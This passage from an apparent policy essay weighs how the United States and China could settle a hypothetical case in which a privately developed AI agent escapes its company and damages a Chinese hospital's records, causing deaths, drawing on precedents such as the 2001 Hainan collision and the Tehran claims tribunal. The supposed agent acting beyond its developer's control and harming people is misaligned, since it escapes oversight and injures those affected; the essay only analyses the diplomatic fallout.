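The process is most likely to fail at this point because the American government may not have the information, just as OpenAI itself did not know of the Medicare entry for weeks. In November Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, but the administration had announced no mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Whoever answers a hotline can pass on only what they know. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step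 in the right direction but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The American official could give a better answer by saying that no agency is known to be involved, that this does not rule out a private company, and that the government has ordered every large laboratory to preserve its records and search them within 48 hours. The order would require legal power, and China would need to believe that the companies had obeyed it. She could also ask for the technical traces of the intrusion, which the laboratories could compare with their logs.

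In the first months, the two governments would need to agree on the facts. Once the company has identified its agent, China will want proof that no American official directed the agent. The company's logs could provide this, but they might also reveal how an advanced model works. China will not want American experts searching a public hospital's network. The Dogger Bank model fits quite well. Each government could appoint two specialists, who would choose a fifth from a country such as Singapore or Switzerland. They would read the logs on the company's premises, receive copies of the damaged records, and answer only three questions: whether this agent caused the damage, whether any official instructed it, and what the damage cost.

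China might reject the answer to the second question, as it rejected the American account of the maps in 1999. The two governments could still reach a settlement if they agreed on a phrase such as "the unintended operation of a privately developed system". But the settlement would fail if either side destroyed or withheld records, because a later discovery would discredit it, as the hidden flight recorders discredited the Soviet account.

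The United States would express regret for the deaths without admitting a breach, and China would want something it could call an apology. Wording that satisfies both governments can be enough to end a crisis between them, even when they don't agree on compensation. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for his death and for the plane's landing without clearance. China presented the letter as an apology, while American officials denied that it was one. China released the 24 American crew members after 11 days. It rejected a payment of about $34,000 as far too small, and the two governments never settled the amount.

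Private ownership would make it easier to pay within a year. The company could pay the hospital and the two families a lump sum of, say, $35 million without approval from Congress, and the American government would not have to defend the honour of its navy or bomber crews. In exchange, China would treat the claim as closed and the hospital would drop any lawsuit.

China could object that a payment from the company lets the American government avoid responsibility. Azerbaijan made that argument about the Russian insurer's money and accepted a settlement only after the Russian state had promised compensation. The governments could meet this objection with an exchange of notes in which the United States passes on the payment and promises to require notice of similar escapes within a fixed time. That promise might matter more to the injured side than the $35 million. But it would also commit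 the United States to regulating its laboratories, which an administration opposed to such rules may refuse to do.

Each leader could defend a settlement at home. Xi could say he had made an American company pay and the American government change its rules. Trump could say no taxpayer money went to China and the United States had admitted nothing. Both would have an interest in protecting trade, as their predecessors did in 1999. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and new American restrictions on AI chips have already strained the relationship. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect changing politics in Washington to test the détente. If the accident became linked to disputes over chips, rare earths or Taiwan, either leader might find it more useful to leave the claim open.

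The obstacles would be different if a Chinese company's agent had damaged an American hospital. Many Chinese laboratories publish their models for anyone to download, which Open Forum says Beijing has encouraged. Investigators who recognised a Chinese model would therefore not know whether a Chinese company, or anyone in China, was running it. American victims and state attorneys general could also sue at once, and might win a default judgment, as Missouri did, while diplomats were still discussing the facts. The American president has some power to stop such lawsuits. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis, under which the government suspended private lawsuits against Iran and sent the claims to a tribunal. A settlement with China would need a similar clause, and the president would have to explain to American victims why the government had suspended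 their lawsuits.
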